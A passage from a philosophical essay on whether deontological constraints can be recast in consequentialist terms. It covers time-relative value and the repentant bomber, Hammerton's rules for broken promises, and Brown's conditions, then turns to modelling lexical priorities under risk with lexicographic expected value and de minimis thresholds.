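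This yields the constraint, but only by limiting what the agent has to count. It does not show that refraining leads to the better outcome, and Schuessler himself grants that two acts of torture are worse than one. To make the theory fully consequentialist, he gives freedom, autonomy and dignity lexical priority over other values. He sees that this is not enough, because two violations of dignity are still worse than one at the higher level, as in the lexical row of the table above. So he also claims that the system of separate accountability itself expresses these values so completely that no loss from upholding it can outweigh the loss from abandoning it. On this view, an agent who tortures one person to prevent two others from being tortured makes the outcome worse by abandoning that system.

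Schuessler tests the claim with the case of an evil emperor who threatens to torture every human being unless the world adopts a consequentialist system of accountability. Strict deontologists, he says, would refuse, because a world that denied the separateness of persons would not be worth living in. He is reconstructing their reasoning, not defending it. Like Setiya's ranking, his is the same for everyone, so a spectator must share the preference for refraining, and Chappell's argument applies to it. Schuessler could answer that Failed Prevention is worse than Six Killings because an ordinary murderer breaks the rules of accountability, while someone who kills to minimize killings rejects them. He would then have to rank the would-be rescuer as worse than the ordinary murderer.

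## When the agent will break a rule whatever she does

In the Mafia case, you would commit one killing and somebody else would commit the other five. Agent-relative value forbids you to kill because it gives your own killing more weight. But sometimes all six killings would be the agent's own. Suppose a woman has planted a bomb that will kill five people tonight. She has since repented, but she can now stop it only by killing an innocent sixth person. Many deontologists think that she may not kill that person, just as a stranger who found the bomb may not.

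Giving extra weight to her own killings doesn't help here, because the weight applies to both options. With a finite weight or a lexical count, consequentialism requires her to kill, and with an infinite weight the options tie.

To forbid the killing, the ranking of outcomes has to depend on the time as well as the agent. Such a time-relative ranking might, for example, give extra weight to what she does now. Let p be the badness, from her present point of view, of a killing she commits now, and let q be the badness of one she commits at any other time. Killing is then worth −p and refraining −5q, so she must refrain if p > 5q. If p is 1,000 and q is 100, killing is worth −1,000 and refraining −500.

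These values change with the date. By tomorrow, killing the sixth person would be a past act with a weight of 100, so she will value that outcome at −100 and the five deaths at −500. She can work out today that she will wish she had killed the sixth person. Chappell complained that quiet deontologists must want other people to do wrong, but this agent will want to have done wrong herself.

### Killers who could kill fewer

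Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, discusses several people in the bomber's position. One is an example from Thomson, who imagined that the surgeon had caused the five patients' organ failures. If he does not operate, he will have killed five people. Thomson concluded that he has no more right to cut up the healthy patient than any other doctor has. At the time he acts, he is choosing between killing one and letting five die, even though letting them die will make him their killer.

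This reasoning gives some support to time-relative value. The bomber can no longer choose whether to plant the bomb. Killing the sixth person is the only killing she can still choose or refuse to commit, so it makes some sense for it to count for more in her decision.

But Kamm's other cases do not fit. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can save five people on the track only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge into its path. Thomson holds that a driver who simply takes his hands off the wheel kills the five rather than merely letting them die. So the driver must choose between killing five now and killing one now, and the extra weight on the present applies to both options. Yet Kamm thinks he may not press the button. In another case, the driver is thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch that would send it toward one person. Like the surgeon, he created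 the danger and can now only kill one or let five die, yet Kamm thinks he may use the switch.

| Case | He acts | He does not act | Time-relative value (p > 5q) | Kamm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who caused the five organ failures operates | −p | −5q | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Driver at the wheel turns the trolley toward one person | −p | −5p | Required | Permitted |
| Driver at the wheel topples the fat man | −p | −5p | Required | Forbidden |
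| Driver thrown clear uses the switch | −p | −5q | Forbidden | Permitted |

Time-relative value gives Kamm's verdicts on the first two cases but not the last two. A defender could dispute her verdict on the switch by appealing to Thomson, who decided in 2008 that even an ordinary bystander may not turn the trolley. Thomson argued that someone who could turn it onto himself, but is unwilling to, may not turn it onto another person, and she extended the conclusion to bystanders who have no such option. Kamm points out that if the fact that five will otherwise be left to die is never a good enough reason to turn the trolley, then the driver beside the switch may not turn it either. The only remaining disagreement would be about the fat man, where both killings happen now, so giving the present extra weight doesn't help. The theorist would have to say that toppling a man is more than five times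 as bad as running one over, which again means deciding which killings are wrong before assigning the weights.

Kamm, by contrast, thinks that someone who will otherwise have killed five people may not do just anything to reduce the number, because it matters how he comes to kill. She thinks the driver may not stop the trolley with a bomb if a fragment would kill a bystander, even though that death would be only a side effect.

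### Four ways to word a constraint

The bomber's case is awkward for deontologists too. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, argues that they have generally failed to say exactly which rule their constraint is. His main example is Sylvia, who has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César and can keep either her promise to César or the other two. In one version, all three promises are due now. In the other, the promise to César is due now and the others next week, and an unforeseen complication has made it impossible to keep all three.

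All of the following rules forbid Sylvia from breaking a promise so that two strangers can keep theirs. They differ on cases where all the promises are her own.

| Rule | All three promises due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: never break a promise | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| If able: never break a promise when you are able to keep your promises | No verdict | No verdict |
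| Lifetime: break as few promises as you can over time | Break César's | Break César's |
| Present-moment: at each moment, break as few as you can at that moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

The same choice arises for killing. Carlo is already throwing a grenade into a crowd when he repents. He cannot stop his arm, but by flicking his wrist he can decide whether the grenade kills one person or two. Both options are wrong under the flat rule, but under the lifetime and present-moment rules he should kill one person rather than two.

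Hammerton argues that these options leave deontologists with a choice between three unwelcome positions. One is to adopt the lifetime or the present-moment rule. Both tell an agent to minimize some total, and Hammerton thinks that a deontologist who accepts either has become an agent-relative consequentialist. It would be odd for morality to require someone to minimize his broken promises if there were nothing good about his not breaking them.

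A deontologist who prefers the flat rule or the if-able rule has no advice for Sylvia. Hammerton allows that there may sometimes be no moral advice to give. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children a concentration camp guard will kill, and there may be no right answer. But Sylvia must break either two promises or one. If she could also break all three, everyone would agree that she should not, but neither rule implies this.

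The deontologist could supply the missing advice by adding another rule for these cases. Hammerton argues that if she adds the lifetime or the present-moment rule, her original rule becomes redundant, because the added rule settles every case by itself. The only other additions he finds even minimally plausible come from philosophers who deny that numbers count in such choices. They would have Sylvia toss a coin, or hold a lottery that gives César one chance in three. By the same reasoning, a rescuer who could save either one person or ten from a flood should toss a coin, or give the one person one chance in eleven. Many deontologists, like everyone else, find this hard to accept.

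The charge of redundancy is the weakest part of the argument. A deontologist can say that Sylvia does wrong if she breaks any promise, but that if she is going to break one, she ought to break as few as possible. Logicians call the second claim a contrary-to-duty obligation. The rule against breaking any promise is then no longer redundant, because it explains why breaking even one is wrong. Hammerton replies that such obligations lead to unresolved logical paradoxes. He adds that the real wrong usually came earlier, when the agent made promises that could not all be kept, or put off the work of keeping them. But in his second version of the case, an unforeseen complication causes the conflict, so Sylvia may have done nothing wrong earlier.

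### Whether "now" deserves extra weight

A consequentialist can accept the first part of the trilemma, since she already wants constraints to be instructions to bring about the best outcome. The present-moment rule is what time-relative value requires when only the agent's own violations are at stake. But on its own, the rule doesn't require Sylvia to take an easy step today to keep a promise that is due next week. Hammerton therefore adds the lifetime rule, ranked below the present-moment rule, to decide cases in which no present promise is at stake.

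For the bomber, this means comparing three numbers in order: the killings she commits now, the killings she commits at any time, and all deaths. Killing the sixth person gives (−1, −1, −1), and refraining gives (0, −5, −5), so she must refrain. If she could defuse the bomb with a phone call, that would give (0, 0, 0), so she would have to make the call.

The ranking is consistent, but it is hard to say why the present should come first. Hammerton reports that deontologists who base constraints on the agent's integrity often accept the lifetime rule. If what matters is that I avoid doing wrong, I should prefer one wrong to five. Those who base constraints on the victim's inviolability usually think Sylvia should keep her promise to César. They object to using him as a means to keep promises to Asha and Beth, and the present-moment rule forbids this because a means nearly always comes before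 its end. So the timing seems to be a proxy for the objection to using people. The proxy fails when the killings involved in the means and the end happen at the same moment, as with the driver and the fat man.

Portmore doesn't use the extra weight, at least for promises. He thinks you may break a promise to help a friend move if this will prevent you from breaking comparable promises on five future occasions. He distinguishes the aim of breaking no promise now from the aim of breaking as few as possible over time, and he lets the second outweigh the first. A consequentialist could treat killing the same way and tell the bomber to kill. That would be simpler than time-relative value, but it would also allow Thomson's guilty surgeon to operate.

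Portmore also answers the complaint that agent-relative theories put the agent's clean hands ahead of the victim. He says a consequentialist must explain right and wrong by a ranking of outcomes, but can explain the ranking itself by the respect owed to persons. This may explain why the sixth person's status should affect the bomber's ranking. But the five people near her bomb have the same status, so it doesn't explain why the date of a killing should matter. Thomson's point that the sixth killing is the only one still up to her remains the best reason for giving it extra weight, but that point doesn't apply to killings she has yet to decide on.

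### Two promises for five o'clock

Unlike the bomber, who can avoid killing anyone now, some agents cannot avoid breaking a rule now. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, uses an example from Peter Vallentyne. David has promised to call his wife at exactly five o'clock and has forgetfully promised to call a friend at the same time. He can call his wife, call his friend, or call neither.

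If a broken promise is infinitely bad, each of these options is worth −∞. They tie, so David may choose any of them, including calling neither person. A finite weight or a lexical count rules out calling neither, because making either call scores −1 and calling nobody scores −2. He may then make either call.

People who believe in moral dilemmas think David does wrong whichever call he makes. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines a genuine moral dilemma as one in which anything the agent does is morally wrong, and so a proper ground for blame or guilt. He adds that the less weight we put on calling an act wrong, the less it matters whether such dilemmas exist.

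A consequentialist can accept part of this. Portmore says that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, because she should care about keeping her promises. Likewise, David can regret the call he did not make and apologize for it. But if guilt involves thinking that one ought to have done something else, a consequentialist who looks only at five o'clock cannot justify David's guilt, because he had no better option. She can criticize only his carelessness in making the second promise.

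When an agent will break a rule whatever she does, a consequentialist can't make all her options wrong by assigning them worse values. On a consequentialist view, an option is wrong only if some alternative is better. If that alternative is also wrong, another must be better still. Because "better than" never leads back to an option already passed, any finite set of options includes at least one that no other beats, and that option is permissible. This holds however bad the options are.

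Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, makes this one of three limits on what consequentializing can do. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds on which an act is right if and only if it brings about the best world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Whether an option is right does not depend on who is choosing.
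- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available.

Constraints violate agent neutrality because each person must avoid her own violations. One might reply that everyone has the same goal, a world that is good relative to the person choosing, much as two runners both aim to win. Brown answers that this shared goal does not yield a single ranking. Nobody has to choose between an outcome relative to me and an outcome relative to you, so a theorist can change how those outcomes compare without changing any verdict.

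Dominance excludes theories that require only a good enough result. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the act that produces 100 is right and the act that produces 80 is wrong, because 80 per cent of 120 is 96. If the options produce 100, 80 and 60, the act that produces 80 is right, although the act that produces 100 is available.

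Absolute constraints are the most likely to break the condition against dilemmas. If violating a right is wrong in every possible situation, and an agent sometimes cannot avoid violating one, then sometimes everything she can do is wrong. Brown thinks consequentialism's inability to accommodate such a theory counts in its favor, because a view that could reproduce any set of verdicts would be empty and because he finds moral dilemmas implausible.

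There is an exception when the agent has infinitely many options. Suikkanen repeats a case of Portmore's in which God will give the world as many units of utility as the whole number an agent names, and none if she names no number. Whatever she says, a larger number would have been better, so even a classical utilitarian must say that she acts wrongly. The exception doesn't apply to David, who has only three options.

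### What it costs to make both calls wrong

Suikkanen thinks the limit can be overcome by changing something else in consequentialism, and he describes five ways to do this. All five produce dilemmas, but with ordinary assumptions about value the dilemmas arise in the wrong cases. Special assumptions can make them arise in the right cases, but the only support for those assumptions is that they give the desired result.

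The most natural change is to say that some outcomes are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. The theorist then stipulates that an act is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. If the outcomes of keeping faith with a wife and keeping faith with a friend are incomparable, neither act passes this test and both are wrong. Brown objects that an act is among the best, and should be permissible, if no alternative has a better outcome. Suppose he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is neither more nor less impressive but incomparable, she has no complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the one she saw.

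Suikkanen's own objection is that incomparability would apply in too many cases. Suppose that causing pain and breaking promises are incomparable evils, and you have promised to meet a friend at a café. A demon tells you that if you go, your friend will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. You should obviously stay away, but on this theory both going and staying away are wrong. The theorist could say that the two evils are incomparable only when the pain is moderate, but it is hard to see any reason for this limit except that it gives the right answer in this case.

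Another change is to raise the standard, so that an act is right only if its outcome is good enough in absolute terms. Both of David's calls might then be wrong. But suppose you have been tricked into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you keep pressing, five billion people will die. If a broken arm falls below the standard, letting go is wrong too. Lowering the standard doesn't solve the problem, because there will always be cases where one outcome is just below it and another is far below. A theorist could instead require the best option to be, say, 15 per cent better than the next best, but then a shopper facing several equally good chocolate bars could not permissibly buy any.

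A theorist can also use two rankings and permit only acts that come first in both. David's call to his wife comes first in the ranking of what is good relative to her, and his call to his friend comes first in the friend's ranking, so neither call is permissible. But buying one brand of soap is better for its makers and worse for their rivals, so on this theory shoppers would constantly face dilemmas. Suikkanen grants in a footnote that this proposal arguably collapses into the one about incomparability, because two rankings that disagree combine into one with gaps.

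Portmore makes a stranger proposal, that the ranking can depend on what the agent actually does. A couple want a child who, if born, would wish strongly never to have existed. Suppose only actual people's preferences count. If the couple have the child, not having it would have been better, and if they don't, having it would have been better. David's choice of call does not change who exists or what they prefer, so this explanation does not apply to his case. The theorist could simply declare that whichever call David makes, the other would have been better. Suikkanen asks what "better relative to an act" could mean, and why anyone should care.

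The last repair changes the list of options. Consequentialists usually judge an act against the alternatives that the agent could have taken. Suppose that we add an impossible one, calling both people at five. If each broken promise counts −1, the outcomes are:

- Calling both (impossible): 0
- Calling his wife: −1
- Calling his friend: −1
- Calling neither: −2

Both possible calls now fall short of the best option on the list, so both are wrong. The figures also show, as the flat rule does not, that calling neither is worse than making one call, so Sylvia can learn from the list that she should break one promise rather than two.

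The difficulty is that some impossible act would nearly always have been better than anything we can do, so if we compare our acts with every impossible act, nearly everything we do is wrong. Suikkanen considers counting an impossible act only if the agent is to blame for its being impossible, a limit with some independent appeal. David would then face a dilemma, because he made the second promise through forgetfulness. Sophie would not, because the guard is to blame for her situation, yet believers in dilemmas are surest that she faces one.

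The repair also removes what made consequentializing attractive. David makes one call, and nothing he could have done would have had a better outcome, yet the theory implies that he acted wrongly. This contradicts the Compelling Idea. A theorist who lets impossible acts set the standard can match the verdicts of someone who believes in dilemmas, but she can no longer say that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome one can.

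## Three drugs that might each kill the patient

David knows that he will break a promise whichever call he makes. In many dangerous situations, people know only that each option has some chance of leading to the wrong they most want to avoid. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor in this position. Her patient has a disease that will kill him if she does nothing. Three drugs would cure it, but any of them might trigger a fatal reaction. The probability is 0.2 for drug A, 0.01 for drug B, and 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million, for drug C. The drugs are otherwise alike. Clearly the doctor should give drug C, or drug B if she has run out of C.

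Smith uses the case to test a simple lexical view, on which saving a life comes before preventing any number of mild headaches. Thomson called this view obviously true, though Alastair Norcross has argued against it. The view concerns all deaths, not only killings, but the same arithmetic applies to any wrong that a theorist considers infinitely bad.

### Why infinite badness permits every drug

Suppose that a death is worth −∞ and a safe cure is worth 0. The expected values are:

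- Drug A: 0.2 × −∞ + 0.8 × 0 = −∞
- Drug B: 0.01 × −∞ + 0.99 × 0 = −∞
- Drug C: 0.00000001 × −∞ + 0.99999999 × 0 = −∞
- No drug: 1 × −∞ = −∞

All four options tie despite the differences between the drugs, so the doctor may give drug A, or give nothing and let the patient die.

Chad Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the Permissiveness Problem. Other writers had described it as paralysis, because they thought a theory with absolute prohibitions would forbid every option that might kill. Lee-Stronach replies that expected value theory tells an agent to choose an option with the highest expected value, even if that value is minus infinity. The doctor's options all have that value, so none is forbidden, just as neither of David's calls is. In another of his cases, someone is forced to play Russian roulette on a victim and must load either five bullets or six. Both acts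 are wrongful, and either might be grounds for shame, compensation or punishment, but he ought to load five because that gives the victim some chance of survival. If a death is worth minus infinity, however, the two options have the same expected value, so the theory permits him to load six.

The number of deaths makes no difference either. Suppose the doctor has two patients with the disease and one dose of drug C. If she uses it, one patient will die, and if she withholds it, both will. These options tie too, so she may withhold it.

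Uncertainty also undermines the original verdict on the surgeon. Suppose that only his own killings are infinitely bad from his point of view, but there is one chance in a million that he will murder somebody later, whether or not he operates today. Refraining then also has an expected value of −∞, so he may cut up the healthy patient. Infinite disvalue therefore forbids murder only to people who are certain that they will otherwise never commit one. A theorist could restrict the infinite badness to killings that the surgeon commits now. That would again forbid him to operate, but it would not help the doctor choose between drugs A and B, because giving either one risks killing the patient now.

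### The axiom that infinite badness breaks

If the value of an outcome is a single number and each headache adds the same amount of badness, a death can be worse than any number of headaches only if it is infinitely bad.

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, considered this way of modelling absolute prohibitions while asking whether decision theory is biased toward consequentialism. They argued that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, but that some variations fit less easily. They concluded that the theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily neutral either. Smith cites their discussion for the point that infinite disutility (infinite badness) can violate one of the standard theory's axioms.

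John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that a ranking of gambles can be represented by finite numbers if it satisfies four axioms. Each outcome gets one number, and the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected value. The axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
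- Independence: if two gambles are each mixed in the same proportion with some third gamble, the mixtures rank in the same order as the original two.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Suppose a safe cure is worth 0 and a safe cure followed by a headache is worth −1. A gamble gives the safe cure with probability p and the patient's death with probability 1 − p. If death is worth −1,000,000, the gamble is as good as the cure with the headache when p is 0.999999. If death is worth −∞, the gamble is worth −∞ for every p below 1, which is worse than the cure with the headache, and 0 when p is 1, which is better. No value of p makes the two equally good, so infinite disvalue violates continuity.

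This isn't necessarily a problem for absolutists. Smith doubts that every acceptable theory of value must satisfy continuity, since many people think one should never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm. Absolutists who agree have a reason to reject continuity that doesn't depend on infinite numbers.

Infinite disvalue also violates independence, and that is harder to defend. Suppose a draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles whether the patient has a fatal reaction. With drug A he dies on tickets 1 to 20, and with drug B he dies only on ticket 1. The drugs have the same result on ticket 1 and on tickets 21 to 100, so by independence we should ignore those tickets when comparing the drugs. On tickets 2 to 20 he lives with B and dies with A, so B must be better. But if his death has a value of minus infinity, any chance of it gives a drug an expected value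 of minus infinity. The two drugs are then equally bad, a result no absolutist has a motive for wanting.

A theorist can satisfy all four axioms and still put one life above any number of headaches if she gives up the assumption that every headache is equally bad. Smith describes a version in which one headache is worth −1, two are worth −1½, three are worth −1¾, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death worth −2 is worse than any number of headaches. Ross would have needed this kind of limit to keep his 1930 view of virtue and pleasure. In Smith's version, the drugs have expected values of −0.4, −0.02 and −0.00000002, which puts them in the right order. But the tenth person's headache is only 1/512 as bad as the first person's, even if they suffer equally. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently.

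### Lexicographic expected value

The alternative is to use a list of numbers for each outcome, as in the pairs that ranked the surgeon's options, and to work out expected values for each place in the list. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each act, with their probabilities.
2. Give each outcome a list of numbers, one for each consideration, with the most important first.
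3. Multiply the first number of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Do the same separately for the second numbers, and so on.
4. Rank the acts by their first totals, using the later totals only to break ties.

The i-th entry for an act A is EVᵢ(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × vᵢ(O), where O ranges over A's possible outcomes and vᵢ(O) is the i-th number of O.

In the doctor's case, let the first number count deaths and the second count headaches. A death is (−1, 0), a headache is (0, −1) and a safe cure is (0, 0). Drug A has a 0.2 probability of causing death and a 0.8 probability of a safe cure, so its expected value is (−0.2, 0).

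| Option | Probability of death | If a death is worth −∞ | Lexicographic expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Drug B | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Drug C | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No drug | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The doctor must give drug C. If a fourth drug were exactly as dangerous as C but gave every survivor a headache, its expected value would be (−0.00000001, −0.99999999). The first entries would tie, and C would be better because it avoids the headaches. If the doctor had two patients and one dose, using the dose would give a first entry just below −1 and withholding it would give −2, so she must use it.

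Lee-Stronach's own example has numbers in both places. A public official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and she thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. The probability that pedestrians will cross the road carelessly is 0.05. If she raises the limit, the outcome is (−1,000, 1) if they are careless and (0, 1) if they are careful. If she keeps the limit, the outcome is (−2, −1) if they are careless and (0, −1) if they are careful. These values are only illustrative. Raising the limit has an expected value of (−50, 1) and keeping it has (−0.1, −1), so she should keep it, although passengers would prefer the change. If deaths were worth minus infinity, both options would be worth −∞ and she could do either.

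Smith thinks that lexicographic expected value also better explains why lives come first. On this view, headaches become morally significant only once someone has taken appropriate precautions against the loss of life. This doesn't imply that a death is a million times, or infinitely many times, as bad as a headache.

### What follows from dropping continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned the possibility of lexicographic values, and Melvin Hausner developed the theory in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954). He dropped continuity but kept completeness, transitivity and independence. He proved that a ranking of gambles satisfies these three axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a list of numbers so that the better gamble always has the higher lexicographic expected value. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough, as in the standard theory. Giving an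 outcome a value of minus infinity fits neither theorem, because it breaks independence.

The theorem leaves a theorist free to add any fixed multiple of the first entry to the second, because this does not change the ranking. She could write a death as (−1, −500) instead of (−1, 0). The second entries matter only when the first entries tie, and then both second entries change by the same amount. So although the list gives numbers to deaths and headaches, it does not imply that a death is as bad as any particular number of headaches.

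Rawls made lexical ordering well known in moral philosophy, but he did not apply it to decisions under risk. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) used Hausner's framework to defend moral priorities against the objection that they give absurd advice when outcomes are uncertain. Smith credits Lee-Stronach with this solution to the problem of permissiveness.

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which two are enough. They suppose that one outcome is unsafe, or "infinitely bad". Their axiom, Safety First, states that any gamble with some chance of this outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. The axiom violates continuity for the same reason as in the headache case, so they assume continuity only for gambles among safe outcomes. They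 prove that a safe outcome has the value (0, u), where u is an ordinary finite number, and the unsafe outcome has the value (−1, 0). A gamble's expected first entry is the negative of its probability of the unsafe outcome, so people with such preferences always choose the safest gamble and use u only to break ties. The paper extends the result to Markov decision processes, a standard model of choices made one after another, assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future. The work is motivated by possible uses in AI safety, where a designer might want a system to put a safety requirement before every other goal.

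### Whether anything is lost by giving up minus infinity

The pair (−1, 0) expresses exactly that a death is infinitely bad, if "infinitely bad" means what Safety First requires. An advocate of infinite disvalue who still wants an infinite number can use one. Mathematicians have number systems with infinite quantities that obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so that 2ω is greater than ω and 0.01ω is less than 0.2ω. If a death is worth −ω and a headache −1, the drugs have expected values of −0.2ω, −0.01ω and −0.00000001ω. These rank in the same order as the pairs, because any finite multiple of ω, however small, is greater than any finite number of headaches. Lee-Stronach notes that Paul Bartha's theory of relative utilities also solves the permissiveness problem without giving up infinite values, but he prefers the lexical approach because it is simpler to explain and departs less from the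 orthodox theory.

The advocate also loses no prohibitions by replacing minus infinity with the lexical ranking. Minus infinity ranks one act above another only when just the worse act has some chance of a death, or when neither does and they differ in lesser matters. The lexical ranking agrees in both cases. The rankings differ only when both acts have some chance of a death, where minus infinity always gives a tie.

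She may want to keep some of those ties. If each killing has a value of minus infinity, the woman who planted the bomb may refuse to kill the sixth person, whereas a pair that counts her killings requires her to kill him. But the same tie would allow her to kill five people to stop a bomb that would kill one. The three-number list that puts her present killings first lets her refuse to kill the sixth person but doesn't let her kill the five.

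Someone might also keep the ties because they believe that deaths do not add up, so that two are no worse than one. The pair used for the doctor conflicts with this belief, since it makes an even chance of two deaths exactly as bad as one certain death. But the belief doesn't require minus infinity. Shakerinava and colleagues give every unsafe outcome the same value, (−1, 0). If we count any outcome in which somebody dies as unsafe, two deaths are no worse than one, but the doctor must still give drug C, because it has the lowest probability that anyone dies.

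The lexical form requires the theorist to make more decisions. If she thinks lying and killing are both absolutely wrong, she can simply value each at minus infinity. To use a list, she must decide whether killings come before lies or share an entry with them, and if they share one, how many lies are as bad as a killing. But she would need to decide this anyway to advise someone who must either lie or kill, since if both acts are valued at minus infinity, either is permitted.

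She therefore loses very little by giving up minus infinity, but doing so doesn't remove the excessive caution that comes with absolute priorities. Suppose that only killings have priority over other harms, and that a fatal reaction to a drug counts as a killing by the doctor. With minus infinity, drug C is worth −∞ and giving nothing is worth −1. With pairs that count killings first and deaths second, drug C is worth (−0.00000001, −0.00000001) and giving nothing is worth (0, −1). On either ranking, the doctor must let the patient die.

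## A drive that carries a tiny risk of killing someone

Everyone does things that might kill somebody. Suppose a friend is getting a headache, and you could make a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers. Smith assumes a one in 10 million chance that the drive will kill an innocent person. Most people would go without hesitating.

If a death is worth −∞ and a headache −1, driving has an expected value of −∞ and staying at home is worth −1. With the lexical pairs used to rank the doctor's drugs, driving is worth (−1/10,000,000, 0) and staying at home is worth (0, −1). Both theories forbid the drive, and would still forbid it if a thousand friends had headaches or the risk were one in 10 trillion.

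The same reasoning rules out cooking on a gas stove or carrying a ladder down the street. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's complaint that people who reasoned like this would have to stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". But staying at home isn't perfectly safe either. Suppose it has one chance in a billion of killing someone, perhaps through a gas leak. With minus infinity, driving and staying at home now tie, as the drugs did, but with pairs you must still stay at home. Since two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death, the second number would hardly ever matter. People would have to spend their lives minimizing the risk of death, however many headaches they could relieve instead.

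The problem also arises in public policy. Some philosophers use lexical values to model the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious threats even when the evidence for them is uncertain. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that such a model leads to paralysis or at least one of two other bad results.

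### Ignoring the smallest risks

Risk assessors call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to leave out of a decision. Lee-Stronach proposed adding this idea to lexicographic expected value, and Smith turned it into a two-step rule. For each act, the agent first drops any outcome with a probability below a set threshold. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and ranks the acts lexically as before.

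If the threshold is one in 5 million, you ignore the fatal accident, which has a probability of one in 10 million, and evaluate the drive as if it were safe.

| Theory | Drive | Stay at home | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | −∞ | −1 | You must stay |
| Lexical pair (deaths, headaches) | (−1/10,000,000, 0) | (0, −1) | You must stay |
| Lexical pair, ignoring risks below 1 in 5 million | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | You may drive |

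Lives still come first when the outcomes are certain, since a certain death is far above any threshold. Smith thinks people may ignore tiny risks but do not have to, so you may drive, but you also do nothing wrong if you take the possible accident into account and stay at home.

Critics doubt that there is a principled way to choose a threshold such as one in 5 million. Lee-Stronach replies that the right threshold depends on the stakes, the quality of the agent's evidence and the time she has. It is whichever threshold would lead her to do best by her own ranked values in that situation if she followed it as a rule. For example, an official who investigated every conspiracy theory would protect the public less well than one who ignored the wildest.

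This justification depends on people's limited time and attention. Lee-Stronach grants that a more capable agent might be able to consider extremely small probabilities, and the original problem would then return. Smith's reason applies to ideal agents too. If you take the possibility of a fatal accident into account, your decision becomes entirely about life and death, and you stop considering your friend's headache. Ignoring the accident lets you see that relieving the headache is worth something. But someone who thinks that lives always come first may answer that you should stop considering the headache if a life really is at risk.

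In one of Lee-Stronach's own examples, applying a threshold reverses what a public official must do. She is again deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and pedestrians' lives come before passengers' satisfaction. This time she thinks that a higher limit would almost certainly make pedestrians careful. If she raises it, the outcome is (−1,000, 1) with probability 0.001, because pedestrians are careless, and (0, 1) otherwise. If she keeps the old limit, the probability that they are careless is 0.45, and the outcome is then (−2, −1). Otherwise it is (0, −1). The expected values are (−1, 1) for raising the limit and (−0.9, −1) for keeping it, so she must keep it. If she ignores the 0.001 probability, raising the limit is worth (0, 1), and she must raise it.

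Lee-Stronach presents this as the right result. But the official is choosing between two risks to pedestrians, not between a tiny risk to them and a benefit to passengers. On Lee-Stronach's figures, raising the limit is worse for pedestrians, at −1 compared with −0.9. The threshold therefore makes a theory that puts pedestrians first recommend the option that is worse for them.

Smith also disagrees with Lee-Stronach about when to drop an improbable outcome. Lee-Stronach leaves it out of the description of the problem, while Smith keeps it in and ignores it only when calculating. This makes a difference when new evidence arrives. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001, so you can ignore the third. If you then learn that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, and you can no longer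 ignore it. Someone who had left the third outcome out of the description could not work out its new probability from the other two.

### Ten million pills

Smith then describes a case that threatens the whole approach. You have a pile of 10 million pills that look the same. One is poisoned and would kill your friend, and any of the others would cure his headache. The probability of handing him the poisoned pill is one in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so you may hand him a pill.

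Now suppose that ten of the pills are poisoned. The probability that your friend dies is one in a million, five times the threshold. But whether you may ignore that probability depends on how you list the outcomes.

| How you divide the outcomes | What you drop | Value of handing over a pill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome for all ten poisoned pills | Nothing | (−1/1,000,000, 0) | Forbidden |
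| One outcome for each poisoned pill | All ten poisonings | (0, 0) | Permitted |
| One outcome for every pill in the pile | Everything | Undefined | None |

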